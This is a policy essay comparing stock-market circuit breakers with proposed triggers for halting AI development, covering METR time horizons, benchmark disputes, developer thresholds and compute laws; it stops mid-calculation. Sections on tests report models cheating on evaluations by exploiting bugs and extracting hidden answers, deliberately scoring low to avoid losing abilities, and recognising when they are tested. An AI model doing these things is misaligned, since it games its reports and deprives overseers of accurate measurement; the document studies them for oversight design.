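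On 5 February 2018, another S&P index failed in a more misleading way. It tracked volatility futures, which rise in price when traders expect larger swings in shares. The index moved so sharply that an undisclosed feature kept repeating an old value, and for parts of the next hour investors saw a badly outdated figure. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2021) announced that it would pay a $9 million penalty to settle with the SEC. Such a feature can keep false prices out of an index, but in a real crash it can hide the fall that should trigger a halt.

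### Why the exchanges preferred an index to a fund

The exchanges could have avoided some of these problems by using the price of SPY, the fund that tracks the S&P 500. Anyone can see its price without relying on S&P to calculate it. On 9 March 2020, SPY also showed a 7% fall more than 20 minutes before the index did.

The working group objected that a sudden burst of orders can move a single fund's price without changing the value of the shares it holds. At 1:25 p.m. on 21 December 2020, SPY jumped from around $365 to $378.46 and dropped back to $367.50 in less than a second. The cause was a flood of orders of a type that one exchange can fill without first checking prices on the others.

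That was a rise of 3.7%, and rises do not trigger the circuit breaker. But suppose SPY had been down 4% when a fall of the same size occurred:

0.96 × (1 − 0.037) = 0.924

If the circuit breaker had used the fund's price, a drop of about 7.6% lasting a fraction of a second would have stopped the whole market for 15 minutes. A burst of orders in one company's shares has far less effect on the index. Even a company that makes up 8% of the index would have to lose 46% of its value to move the index by 3.7%. Trading in a single fund can also pause under Limit Up-Limit Down, which would leave the circuit breaker without a current price.

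The exchanges could deal with one-second jumps by averaging SPY's price over a minute, or by requiring the fall to last that long, as South Korea does with its index. This would delay a halt slightly but might still trigger it sooner than an index full of old prices would. Trading pauses in SPY would remain a problem.

The working group also compared the S&P 500 with six other indices. The Dow is much narrower, and the Nasdaq-100 covers only companies listed on Nasdaq. The Russell 3000 and the Wilshire 5000 are broader, but they include smaller companies whose shares are more likely to be paused or not yet trading. The S&P 500 is broad enough to represent most of the market's value, and on a normal day nearly all its shares start trading soon after the market opens.

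### What it takes to cause a fall

Causing a reading is easier when a few companies dominate the index. If only some companies fall and the rest stay unchanged, the fall they need is

Required fall = threshold / combined weight of those companies

In June 2026 Samsung Electronics and SK hynix made up nearly 55% of the KOSPI, according to The Indian Express (2026). If both fell by about 14.5% (8 / 0.55), the index would fall by 8% and trigger a halt, even if no other share moved. This is possible because Korean rules allow a share to fall by up to 30% in a day.

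On 23 June, the day of the halt, the two chipmakers each fell more than 12% and the index fell about 10%. At 12%, they would account for 6.6 percentage points of the index's fall. The rest of the market would then have fallen by an average of 7.6%, so the selling was broad even though the chipmakers caused most of the fall.

The S&P 500 is less concentrated. At the end of 2025, its two largest companies made up roughly 15% of the index and its ten largest roughly 40%. For their losses alone to pull the index down 7%, the two largest would each have to fall about 47%, or the ten largest about 17.5% each. Trading in shares falling that quickly would probably pause several times under Limit Up-Limit Down, giving other traders time to buy.

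The money needed to force a 7% fall is harder to estimate. The companies in the S&P 500 are worth roughly $60 trillion, so a fall of that size removes about $4.2 trillion. The economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated in 2021 that each dollar investors move out of the share market lowers its total value by about five dollars. At that rate, a manipulator would have to sell about $840 billion of shares. If the price fell steadily during the sale and then recovered, the manipulator would have sold the shares for an average of 3.5% less than they were worth, losing about $29 billion.

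Causing a brief fall when investors are frightened could take much less selling. In the flash crash of 2010, one $4.1 billion sale of futures helped cause a fall of more than 5%. A manipulator could also wait until the index was close to the 7% threshold. If the S&P 500 were already down 6.9%, the last tenth of a percentage point would take about $12 billion of selling on Gabaix and Koijen's figure, and perhaps far less if there were few buyers.

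Prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of helping to cause the 2010 crash. He placed large orders to sell S&P 500 futures that he meant to cancel before anyone could accept them, which made it look as though many people wanted to sell. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to this practice, called spoofing. How much he contributed to the crash is uncertain, since he switched off his program about five minutes before futures reached their lowest price. The case was about his conduct, and nobody needed to correct the Dow's readings for that afternoon.

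Few people would gain much from causing a halt. A bank could profit from moving LIBOR by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, because its payments changed with every movement in the rate. By contrast, the circuit breaker doesn't trigger when the S&P 500's loss for the day grows from 3% to 4%. Even if someone pushed the loss to 7%, they would get a 15-minute break in trading, which is worth little to most people. Someone who has bet on lower share prices gains from the fall itself, but the halt then gives others time to find out why prices dropped.

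### False news that moves real prices

Spreading a false story can cost far less than selling billions of dollars of shares. At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell almost 1%, erasing about $136 billion of market value, then recovered within minutes.

A larger move followed a mistaken report on 7 April 2025. The S&P 500 had been down as much as 4.7% that morning because of new tariffs. Traders then read that a White House adviser had said President Trump was considering a 90-day pause. The index jumped to a gain of 3.4%, adding more than $2 trillion to share values in about ten minutes, and lost the gain after the White House called the report false. Two days later, Trump announced a 90-day pause.

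The index was accurate on both days because people really were buying and selling at those prices, even though their reasons were wrong. On 7 April, a false report of even higher tariffs could have triggered a halt if it had pushed the index about 2.4% below the morning's low. A seller could then have complained about whoever spread the report, but not about the index reading.

A halt would be quite a good response to such a mistake. Reporters and officials would have 15 minutes to correct the story before anyone else sold because of it, and trading would then resume.

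### The cases side by side

Seven properties could explain why people rarely dispute a circuit breaker's reading:

- **Independent contributors:** The reading comes from many people who risk their own money when they trade.
- **Continuous publication:** New values appear so often that a false one stands out.
- **Known formula:** Anyone can see how the inputs become a reading.
- **Fixed threshold:** People know the value in advance.
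- **No certifier:** Nobody has to estimate the reading or declare that it has reached the threshold.
- **Short, reversible response:** Mistakes are cheap, and trading soon resumes.
- **Closeness to the harm:** The measure tracks what people actually want to prevent or pay for.

| Case | Independent contributors | Continuous publication | Known formula | Fixed threshold | No certifier | Short, reversible response | Close to the harm |
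|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US halts, 1997 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| US flash crash, 2010 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Chinese halts, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| US halts, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Korean halts, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Korean sidecars, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
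| Cancelled US trades, 2010 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Knight Capital's trades, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Nickel, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| LIBOR | No | No | Yes | Not a trigger | No | No | Yes |
| Argentina's securities | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes |

No official has to confirm a breach before the circuit breakers halt trading. *SIP Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Overview*, from the CTA Plan, the body responsible for one of the processors, specifies that trading in IEX-listed shares halts immediately when the processor's message arrives.

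The cases of nickel, LIBOR and Argentina's securities all depended on someone's judgement or calculation, and their consequences were large and hard to reverse. The nickel case also lacked a known formula and a fixed threshold. Argentina's contract had both, but its securities, like LIBOR, lacked independent contributors and continuous publication.

A published formula and a fixed threshold are therefore not enough to prevent a dispute over the reading if one side controls the inputs.

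The last column reverses the pattern in most of the others. The nickel executives asked directly whether the market was disorderly, whereas a share index is only a rough guide to a breakdown in trading, as the events of 1997 and 2010 showed. People can easily agree on how far an index has fallen, partly because its fall is a simpler fact than the breakdown they fear, but they still argue over the rule.

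Eleven cases are too few to show which property matters most, especially since several of the properties tend to occur together. The case of Knight Capital, the firm with the faulty trading software, separates two of them, a fixed standard and low stakes. Knight lost about as much in 2012 as Elliott later claimed over nickel, and both losses were permanent. Elliott spent more than two years in court arguing about an executive's judgement, while Knight faced a fixed 30% standard and had little to argue about. The fixed percentage seems to have limited the dispute even though the stakes were high. The comparison is imperfect, since Knight had made the trades by mistake and needed rescuing within days.

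### Too little to fight over

A simpler explanation is that nobody bothers to dispute a 15-minute halt, because it costs most investors little and proving that the index was slightly wrong could take longer than the halt.

This is probably a large part of why there have been no lawsuits. But people in the industry do fight the design of halts. The trading firm Optiver argues in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that markets should allow trading at all times, especially when prices are volatile, and wants changes to halts outside normal hours and just after the opening. If halts matter enough for firms to campaign against the rule, they should matter enough for someone to complain about a wrong reading.

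Longer closures, such as those of October 1997 and January 2016, also led to no known dispute over the index reading, though private disputes may have gone unreported.

Another possible reason readings are seldom disputed is that they are rarely close to the threshold. In China and on all four days in March 2020, the index fell well past the threshold after a halt, which left little to argue about. The KOSPI's halt on 15 October 2026 was very close and still caused no public dispute, but a single case is weak evidence.

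### Immunity and consent

United States law makes it very hard to sue an exchange over a halt. Federal courts have given exchanges absolute immunity from claims for damages over how they perform their regulatory duties.

*Barbara v. New York Stock Exchange* (1996), a case brought by a former floor clerk, established this immunity for disciplinary proceedings. In *Sparta Surgical v. National Association of Securities Dealers* (1998), a company sued the association, which then ran Nasdaq, for suspending trading in the company's shares on the day of a public offering. The court held that immunity applied even if the association had acted capriciously.

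*DL Capital Group v. Nasdaq* (2005) is the case that comes closest to a dispute over a circuit breaker. Nasdaq had stopped trading in one company's shares after a sudden plunge and later cancelled trades. A firm that lost money accused Nasdaq of fraud for not announcing sooner that it would cancel them. The court dismissed the claim because Nasdaq was immune from suits over its regulatory actions, and it refused to make an exception for fraud.

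Immunity does not cover an exchange's ordinary business. In *Weissman v. National Association of Securities Dealers* (2007), an appeals court allowed an investor to sue over advertisements that promoted a company's shares. After Nasdaq's systems failed during Facebook's first day of trading in 2012, a judge let investors pursue claims about the design and testing of its software. If poor software caused a false halt, an exchange might therefore be unable to get a resulting lawsuit dismissed at once.

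Immunity can explain why few people win damages from exchanges, but it does not explain why they do not complain. DL Capital and Sparta sued anyway, and investors can take complaints to the SEC. Elliott and Jane Street also went to court against the London Metal Exchange, which had strong legal protection from damages. S&P is not an exchange, so immunity does not obviously protect it if it publishes a wrong value. American immunity does not apply in China or South Korea.

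Consent does not distinguish the cases well either. Brokerage firms agree to an exchange's rules, including the circuit breaker, when they become members. But the London Metal Exchange's members had also agreed to its rules, and Argentina's investors had bought securities with the growth conditions written into them, and both groups still sued.

What members consented to matters, because a member who accepts a halt at a 7% fall knows exactly what will trigger it, while one who accepts a power to deal with disorder must trust someone else to recognise disorder. Consent may therefore help a fixed threshold work without separately explaining the lack of disputes.

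### The closure that has never happened

A 20% fall in the S&P 500 would be a harder test of all these explanations. No fall has triggered the full-day closure under the present rule, and in 2022 the SEC acknowledged that it had no data on how markets would respond.

While planning a simulation of the procedure in June 2019, exchanges found that they had different plans for reopening the morning after a 20% halt. They also found that one of the two processors would have rejected the listing exchanges' closing prices after such a halt and left them out of its public feed. They fixed both problems in March 2020, the month of the four halts, and successfully tested the new reopening procedure that September.

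S&P would calculate the index the same way at the 20% threshold as at 7%, but much more money would depend on the result. If the index closed at 7,000 the day before, a reading of 5,600 at 11:00 a.m. would shut the market for the day, while 5,601 would leave it open. An investor with options expiring that afternoon could gain or lose a large sum because of that one-point difference, and would have good reason to check S&P's calculation.

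## AI capability scores and developers' thresholds as possible triggers

Most proposed AI triggers would measure what a model can do, such as help someone build a weapon or finish a long programming job on its own. A share index is calculated from trades that people make anyway, but someone has to design a test for an AI model, run it and interpret the result. Often the company that would have to stop does all of this itself.

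### If-then commitments

A developer that makes an if-then commitment promises to have particular safeguards ready if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready in time. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

Karnofsky's main example of what he calls a tripwire is an AI model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer with such a model would have to stop users from getting that advice and stop thieves from copying the model. If it could not, it should not deploy or even store the model. People who disagree about how soon such models will arrive can still agree on this commitment, because it requires little of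 developers until one does.

As with a circuit breaker, the condition and the response are both known beforehand, but it is much harder to measure whether the condition has been met. The most direct test would be to have amateurs try to make the weapon with the model's help and compare them with a group that had no model, but that is far too dangerous. Testers can instead use harmless stand-in tasks or ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on the questions probably can't advise on a weapon, but one that does well may not be able to either. Karnofsky therefore suggested a buffer, so that developers act when tests suggest the capability is near.

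An earlier scheme, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), extends the response to competitors. Whenever a model fails a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities, "the developer pauses certain research and development activities", and other developers pause related work. They resume after analysing the capability and putting precautions in place.

### Conditions that people have proposed

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes automated measures, modelled on those in the stock market, to slow or stop AI agents in an economy where many of them deal with one another. It cites Sifat and Mohamad's 2019 survey of research on trading halts. The measures would take effect "upon having identified a breach of the risk and volatility thresholds". Indicators include a rapid increase in transactions between agents, one group's unusual hold on resources, and the rate at which agents create new tools.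 Responses would range from higher transaction costs for particular agents to "a full, system-wide pause on all non-essential agentic activity". Activity would resume after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

A computer could count transactions between agents every second, much as S&P calculates its index. But the proposal gives no values for its thresholds, and a person may decide how long a pause lasts. The proposal also wouldn't stop a developer from training a dangerous new model, because it controls only agents already in use.

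Other proposals concern development itself. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, proposes that developers "halt when METR's p50 time horizon crosses 2 months", as judged by an independent body. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and its p50 time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. The post picks two months because a good researcher might need that long to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It concedes that the figure is somewhat arbitrary but says that having a concrete one matters more.

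Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes a threshold of "AI that could drive 3X faster software progress than 2020-23". Suppose better methods now halve the computing needed to train a given model each year. Tripling that pace would mean three halvings a year, which would cut the computing needed to an eighth. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI that does AI research, with policy responses and measurable indicators for each.

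Some conditions have no numerical threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a verifiable way to slow or pause development if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Another LessWrong post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, imagines conditions that someone might have written in 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive people, and argues that models have "now done or nearly-done all of those things". If meeting such a condition halted development, a great deal of money would depend on whether a model had met it or only nearly met it.

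### How a set of tasks becomes a time horizon

Of these measures, METR's time horizon is the best developed. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it to the public, and the calculation works roughly like this:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, that range from very short to very long.
2. People with the relevant skills do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
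3. The model attempts the same tasks, and METR records whether it succeeds.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
5. The time at which the curve passes 50% is the time horizon.

The curve has the form

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the time horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

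Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's values for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, as about 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. These two points imply that b is about 0.6, which gives the rest of the curve:

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 6 hours | 60% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

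The curve is so flat that a few more successes or failures on long tasks can move the time horizon by many hours. METR's 95% confidence interval for this model runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. If a rule had set the threshold at 24 hours, the best estimate would be below it, but nobody could be confident that the model's true time horizon was. The S&P 500 has no such interval because S&P calculates it from the prices of all its member stocks, not a sample.

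### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating it meant exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that a task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

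| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | — |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

The proposed two-month threshold shows how much the choice matters. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours. The LessWrong post assumes that time horizons double every 3.5 months, so the wait until a model reaches the threshold would be

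Months = 3.5 × log₂(350 / present time horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left. The wait is about 17 months from 11.3 hours, about 8 months from 71 hours, and less than six weeks from 270 hours.

A rule set in advance could count cheating as failure. Someone would still have to decide whether a particular shortcut was cheating, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat. A developer close to the threshold could argue that several successful attempts had broken the rules, and its critics could disagree. Both sides would accept the threshold and the formula but dispute the score.

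METR had no reliable time horizon for the model, so it judged from the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones.

### Human times and changing tasks

Human completion times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, notes that METR averages the times of successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. Including failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would put GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours anywhere from about 5 to 26 hours.

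The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every version of this analysis. This makes sense, because an error that affects all models alike cancels out in the ratio of two time horizons. A trigger based on faster doubling might therefore be harder to dispute than one based on a particular task length. But it would react later, since estimating a change in the rate takes several models. METR may also have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, and any resulting bias remains untested.

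*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. It finds that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as those that take 30 minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the broader objection that AI capability has "no good y-axis", meaning no scale whose units each represent the same amount of improvement, the way degrees do for temperature. This is a bigger problem for forecasting a trend than for a trigger, which only needs to separate models above a threshold from those below it, but it does make the threshold harder to choose.

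METR also has to change its tasks as models improve. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) switched to a new set of tasks and new testing software, and recalculated the time horizons of 14 of 33 models. The estimates changed, though most stayed within their earlier confidence intervals. S&P adjusts its divisor so that a new member doesn't move the index, but METR has no equivalent. A revision could therefore push an unchanged model past a threshold, much as a new base year changed Argentina's growth figure for 2013.

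Keeping the tasks fixed would prevent this until models completed nearly all of them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, warns that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Designing an evaluation is closer to real research than fixing a program, but a computer can't mark it, so a developer could dispute the marks.

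METR does not publish very often. When Metavert read METR's data on 6 October 2026, the last logged update was from 8 May, whereas the stock index that can trigger a trading halt updates every second.

### Tests and real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, released eight months earlier, could already complete about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data like these to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates AI's ability to do real tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research institute. None met the standard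 Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its own index of AI capabilities.

Naam is probably right that success on tidy tasks exaggerates what a model can do in an office. But the comparison with OpenAI's figures is loose, because OpenAI used different tasks and estimated the success rates itself. Real research tasks would be a better measure for a trigger meant to detect automated AI research, but only the companies have the data.

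Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or problems, are simpler to score than long tasks, but the same model can still get different scores on the same benchmark. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with a harness that had features OpenAI designed to manage which information stays available to the model. A trigger set at 80% would have halted development only if it used the score from the second harness.

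The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models' scores, so a rule could specify the harness, or surrounding software, that produced it. OpenAI's critics might object that the rule ignores what the model can do with better software. That objection would be serious, since a dangerous user would choose the better software.

Test questions can also contain errors. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. A model that correctly solved a problem with a wrong answer key would have lost a mark. On a test of a few dozen problems, one or two such marks could decide whether a model had reached a threshold.

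### A model that recognises the test

An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test than it does in ordinary use, so testers can record its answers perfectly and still get a misleading result. Share prices don't have this problem, because a sale at $95 sets the same price whether or not the seller knows that S&P is tracking it.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. The human comparison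 group scored 0.92.

*Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke et al., 2024) provides evidence that models can deliberately do badly on tests. The researchers gave models an arithmetic test along with a document explaining what would happen afterwards. In one version, a score above 50% would lead the developer to remove the model's mathematical ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of the questions correctly when the document gave it a reason to do well, and 34% when it gave a reason to do badly. The 50% threshold was in effect a small automatic trigger, and the model scored below it.

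The experiment was artificial because the model could read exactly what would happen at 50%. It does not show that models hold back on METR's tasks. But a real trigger for halting AI development would be public, and information about it would probably appear in future models' training data. METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. That model's cheating raised its scores, while holding back would lower them, and both might happen in the same test.

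Human testers can also lower a score without meaning to. Karnofsky pointed out that a model may show a dangerous ability only after better prompting, further training or access to more tools. He recommended having skilled researchers try hard to get the model's best performance. A developer that wanted to stay under a threshold could make less effort, and an outsider would struggle to prove it.

### When developers judge themselves

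The largest developers have written thresholds into their policies, but mostly in words rather than numbers. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) calls the companies' risk thresholds "not well-defined" and notes that their policies generally don't specify the tests that would detect a breach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of only 25% for its policy on halting development. The company had promised to "pause development when necessary" but hadn't specified the conditions that would require a pause.

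The top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is called Critical. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level in hacking ability. It designated Astra as Critical 25 days later, on 1 September, whereas stock exchanges can tell immediately whether the S&P 500 has fallen 7%. OpenAI reasonably tightened its controls in August without waiting to be certain. Two days after the designation, it began releasing the model with limits on its hacking abilities. As with the designation, it was up to OpenAI to decide whether those limits were good enough for a Critical model.

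The same framework has a Critical threshold for AI that improves AI. The LessWrong post on OpenAI's red line quotes two ways to reach it. One is to build "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and to do so "sustainably for several months". At that point, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

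*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that nobody has defined what counts as equal progress or how long "several months" is. If it means six months, models improving at five times 2024's pace would make 30 months' worth of progress at that year's pace before the halt began. Another clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a comparable model without similar safeguards.

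Outsiders have some part in this. METR concluded in June that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the threshold for self-improvement. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Anthropic's threshold of two

Anthropic's policy contains the nearest thing to a number. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions for what the company calls dramatic acceleration:

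1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. AI's automation of that research is a plausible cause, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

METR investigated Anthropic's pace of development for 11 weeks and published its results on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2. METR also thought that AI had caused most of the acceleration, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

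That same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thought Anthropic had already met it.

The baseline alone could explain the difference. METR compared recent progress with the rate before October 2025, while the policy uses the rate before AI contributed much. If AI had already sped up progress by 10% by October 2025, 1.9 times that rate would be 1.9 × 1.1 = 2.09 times the older one. The policy also covers progress that Anthropic only expects, so a forecast might be enough. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports earlier estimates of at least 1.5 and then about 1.7, so a forecast of 2 would have been plausible.

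Outsiders can't settle the question because they can't see the evidence. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index and cover unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though much of it had several plausible interpretations. "We redacted a lot," Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details would show other companies how to go faster. This is a fair reason for secrecy, but the secrecy makes the measure a poor trigger, because a trigger works best when people can check it.

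Anthropic also publishes a measure of the share of its AI research that its own models lead. This share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to ratings the company made using its own models. Like a bank's LIBOR submission, the figure is an estimate by a party with an interest in the result. Anthropic might want a high figure to impress investors, or a low one if the measure could trigger a halt.

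OpenAI believes companies should have to track and report indicators of AI self-improvement. This would let outsiders compare companies, but the figures would still come from the companies themselves.

The response tied to a threshold can change, as can the capability score. Anthropic's policy in 2024 committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, but the company removed that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. China's regulator also withdrew its circuit-breaker rule at short notice after the trading halts of January 2016, but unlike Anthropic, the traders bound by the rule could not rewrite it themselves.

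### The case for expert judgement

A number chosen today may be badly wrong in two years, as the Dow's 250-point threshold became in the 1990s. *AI Breakout Time*, a proposal for an enforceable pause, calls for a threshold that is "adaptive rather than fixed" and that people can lower at short notice. It argues that each new model helps to build the next, so a capability that gives people a year to prepare today may give them only a few months later.

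Experts can also weigh evidence that a formula can't handle. They could reject the 270-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because it rests on cheating, or act despite a low score if they suspected the model was holding back. Developers can train a model to do well or badly on a known test, but they would find it harder to prepare for a panel that may ask for something new.

The drawback is that nobody knows in advance what the experts will decide, and they may disagree after seeing the same material. METR saw the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the nickel case, judges could at least consider whether the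 exchange's decision was reasonable under the law, but a company's voluntary policy offers no such test.

A rule could combine the two by having a fixed threshold trigger a brief pause and letting experts decide what happens next, as *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests for agents. The developer would then have less reason to contest the measurement, because crossing the threshold would by itself cause only a short delay. But the experts' decision would still be open to dispute.

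### The candidates and the seven properties

The columns are the properties that made a share index hard to dispute.

| Candidate | Independent contributors | Continuous publication | Known formula | Fixed threshold | No certifier | Short, reversible response | Close to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers for AI agents | Partly | Yes | Not set | Not set | Partly | Partly | Partly |
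| METR's time horizon, halt at two months | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| ARC-AGI-3 or FrontierMath score | No | No | Partly | Not set | Partly | Not set | No |
| OpenAI's Critical level for hacking | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's twofold acceleration | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | No fixed pause | Yes |
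| Anthropic's share of research led by AI | No | No | No | Not set | No | Not set | Partly |

Thousands of traders set the level of the S&P 500, and each loses money by selling a share for less than it is worth, whereas an AI developer may save money by underreporting a capability. METR is independent of the developers, but it is one organisation and relies on them for access to unreleased models.

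The circuit breaker for AI agents meets the criteria best because it would count activity as it happens. It only partly meets the criterion of independent contributors, since one company might run a large share of the agents and could change their behaviour all at once.

The developers' thresholds most closely tied to harm are also the vaguest. OpenAI's depend on whether a model could automate research or carry out serious attacks, and neither ability has a standard unit of measurement. Benchmark scores do have standard units, but a high score on mathematics problems does not show what safeguards a model needs.

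A circuit breaker's response may be its hardest property to copy. Safeguards against theft or misuse can take months to build, and a developer that halted until they were ready could lose its lead and a great deal of revenue. It would therefore have good reason to check METR's tasks one by one for errors in how long each is said to take a human.

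## AI indicators measured outside the laboratories

Capability scores make poor triggers largely because developers run many of the tests, hold the evidence and would bear the cost of a halt. Other figures are, or could be, measured outside the laboratories. Laws set thresholds for the computing used to build a model, researchers study data centres from satellite images, exchanges publish share prices all day, and companies report break-ins to their systems. Some of these figures would be much harder to dispute than a time horizon, but it is less clear that they track danger.

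### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Three laws use it as a threshold:

| Law | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk"; the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model and reduce its risks |
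| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | The developer must publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents; the largest developers must also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ | Duties similar to California's |

None of these thresholds halts anything. In Europe a developer that has passed the threshold can still argue that its model is an exception.

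One way to count the operations starts from the hardware:

Operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 8-bit format that most large training runs now seem to use. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 of these chips for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, at 35% utilisation:

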